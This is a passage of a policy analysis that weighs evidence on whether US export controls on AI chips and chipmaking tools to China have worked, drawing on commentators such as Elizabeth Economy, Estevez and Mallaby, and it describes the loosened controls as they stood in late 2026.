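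Economy appeared on a podcast recorded on 12 May (Hoover Institution, 2026) with Sarah Beran, a former senior director for China and Taiwan at Biden's National Security Council. Beran said that the Biden administration had worked too little with industry, but that it was also dangerous to let companies' interests override the country's. Economy agreed that the right policy lay somewhere in between, and spoke loosely of "a balance to be found" between trading export controls for revenue and keeping business more at arm's length. She was probably thinking of Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China for a fee. At Aspen she had treated bargaining over controls as an inconsistency, so this sounds like a softer position, but one aside is weak evidence that she has changed her mind.

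Economy also said that while in office she had worked on Raimondo's speech at MIT, which followed the structure of Blinken's and added a part on cooperation. In it, Raimondo adopted Sullivan's aim, but Economy did not say which passages she had worked on. Her work on the speech is the closest known link between her and the controls, and it concerns how the department explained them rather than who wrote them. Beran mentioned in passing that Economy had travelled with Raimondo, but did not say where.

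Two other episodes from 2026 reveal less about her own views. On 27 April she spoke with Randy Schriver and Mike Kuiken, of a commission that advises Congress on China. According to the Hoover Institution (2026) summary, they discussed whether the government should coordinate export controls better with sanctions and trade policy. On 5 October, in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), she asked the economist Martin Chorzempa whether the two countries were in an AI race. He described three races: for the most capable models, for adoption at home and for adoption abroad. He also weighed the trade-offs of chip controls.

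### Have the controls worked?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the cautious phrase "mixed success", with the successes mostly in chips and the disappointments mostly in AI models.

Estevez, no longer at BIS, defended the controls in January 2026 in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026). He said the Chinese were "not even close" and were a couple of generations behind, and that the limits on chipmaking tools had impaired their ability to make cutting-edge chips or produce them in quantity. He also rejected the argument that American companies needed Chinese sales to pay for innovation, saying they could sell to data centres elsewhere.

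Estevez's defence is a little awkward for the policy. Sullivan had announced in 2022 that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough. Estevez was describing a success by the older standard, but judging the policy by Sullivan's requires knowing how much larger or smaller the lead would have been without the controls, and he did not say.

Production figures are stronger evidence. In a June 2026 paper for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, David Feith cited an estimate that American production that year would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei's would equal 62,000 to 160,000. American production would therefore be 43 to 111 times Huawei's. The comparison leaves out China's other chipmakers, its imports and its stockpiles, and Chinese factories were already well behind in 2022. Even so, the rules that kept the best tools out of those factories very likely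 explain part of a gap this large.

Chinese buyers have confirmed the shortage. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who said in May 2025 that limited chips and computing resources were "the most severe problem". Executives who want permission to import may exaggerate their shortages, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Alibaba and Tencent were pressing Beijing for access to Nvidia's H200, which they probably would not have done if Chinese chips had been good enough. CSIS thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that without the controls China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips.

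The evidence from AI models points the other way. Goodrich had already said in December 2024 that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were very close behind the Americans. FDD Action, an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, reported in its *Secure Line Readout* (2026) that Chinese models' share of worldwide AI use rose from about 1 per cent in 2025 to 30 per cent in 2026, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). In June 2026 the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot released several more highly capable models that anyone can download, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Open or Closed*.

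Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China that he had supported the controls in January 2023 because it seemed plausible that they would stop China from getting frontier AI and create a big American lead. By 2026 he was arguing that they had failed, and he debated this with his colleague Chris McGuire in CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. Mallaby is right that the controls did not keep China out of advanced AI. But how widely a model is used is a poor measure of its capability, since people also choose models because they are cheap or free. A country can also have good models and still lack the chips to train larger ones or serve more customers.

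Smuggling has also weakened the controls. An opinion article from the Daily Caller News Foundation describes a network that federal authorities shut down in January 2026. It had bought Nvidia chips through front buyers and relabelled them with a fictional company's name before sending them towards China. Two months later prosecutors charged three more people, accusing them of ordering about 750 servers. Such cases show that the controls can be evaded and that Chinese buyers still want the chips enough to take the risk, but they don't show how many chips reached China.

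### Did they speed up China's own industry?

The first part of Economy's second claim, that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, is well supported. She mentioned to Goodrich that Beijing had invested a billion yuan in semiconductors in 1996, and Goodrich cited a 2014 plan for a world-leading industry by 2030. Spending has risen since the controls. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation article, the new phase of China's national chip fund, launched in 2024, is worth roughly $47.5 billion. It is harder to show that the controls caused the increase, as Goodrich told her, but losing access to foreign chips and tools very likely made Beijing more willing to pay for its own.

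China can invest more without becoming self-sufficient, however. If the estimate Feith cites is right, Huawei still makes only a tiny fraction of what American companies do. FDD Action says three things will decide whether China catches up: advanced memory, the packaging that joins chips together and the making of the processors themselves. It says China is progressing on the first two, but that both are physically difficult. Economy's March 2025 wording, that the controls had "accelerated Chinese investment", is therefore safer than her earlier suggestion that they had accelerated the whole process.

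Critics think the controls backfired by taking revenue that would have paid for American companies' research and giving Chinese chipmakers customers who had no other supplier. In their view, the money and experience those customers provide will in time give China a rival industry that it might not otherwise have had. Macchiavelli, in *Back & Forth 5*, a set of opposed essays published by CSIS, argues that controls do more harm than good. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that selling to China diverts money from Chinese competitors, finances the next American chips and keeps Chinese AI companies dependent on American technology.

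This argument's weak point is Beijing's likely response. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese government has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill the gaps. In that case, American sales would supply China's AI companies without doing much harm to its chipmakers. In November 2026, Emily Harding of CSIS said that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that sales would hold back China's industry (EconoTimes, *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, 2026). The critics may still be right that the controls convinced Beijing it could never rely on American chips, but if so, lifting the controls would not change its mind.

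Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, comes closest to Economy's position. He argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and that the government should pair targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation at home.

### The controls in December 2026

Washington still restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, but it now allows some exceptions for a fee. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most advanced AI chip, to China and that the government would take 25 per cent, as Freifeld and Alper reported for Reuters. AMD and Intel would get similar permission. Sullivan called the decision "nuts". The H200 scores about 15,800 under the 2022 formula, more than three times the original threshold.

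According to CEPA's *US Chips and China*, the administration moved in January 2026 to case-by-case licensing for certain advanced chips, where BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. It also gave TSMC a licence to send American chipmaking tools to its factories in China. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that the bureau was considering applications for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. The conditions include testing in the United States, caps on volume and the fee, which took the form of a tariff, according to PYMNTS. Beran told Economy in May that Biden's framework was still mostly in place but had begun to erode.

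Some lawmakers want to tighten export controls again. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills, according to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that AI chips stay where they are authorised to be. In June the government went further than Biden had by putting export controls on Anthropic's two most capable AI models, but it later lifted those controls.

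McFaul (2026) noted in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a scandal broke over Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November, and that Trump travelled to China soon afterwards. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China could exploit. On 2 December the research firm Rhodium Group described a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), it considers a path between the two more likely than either.
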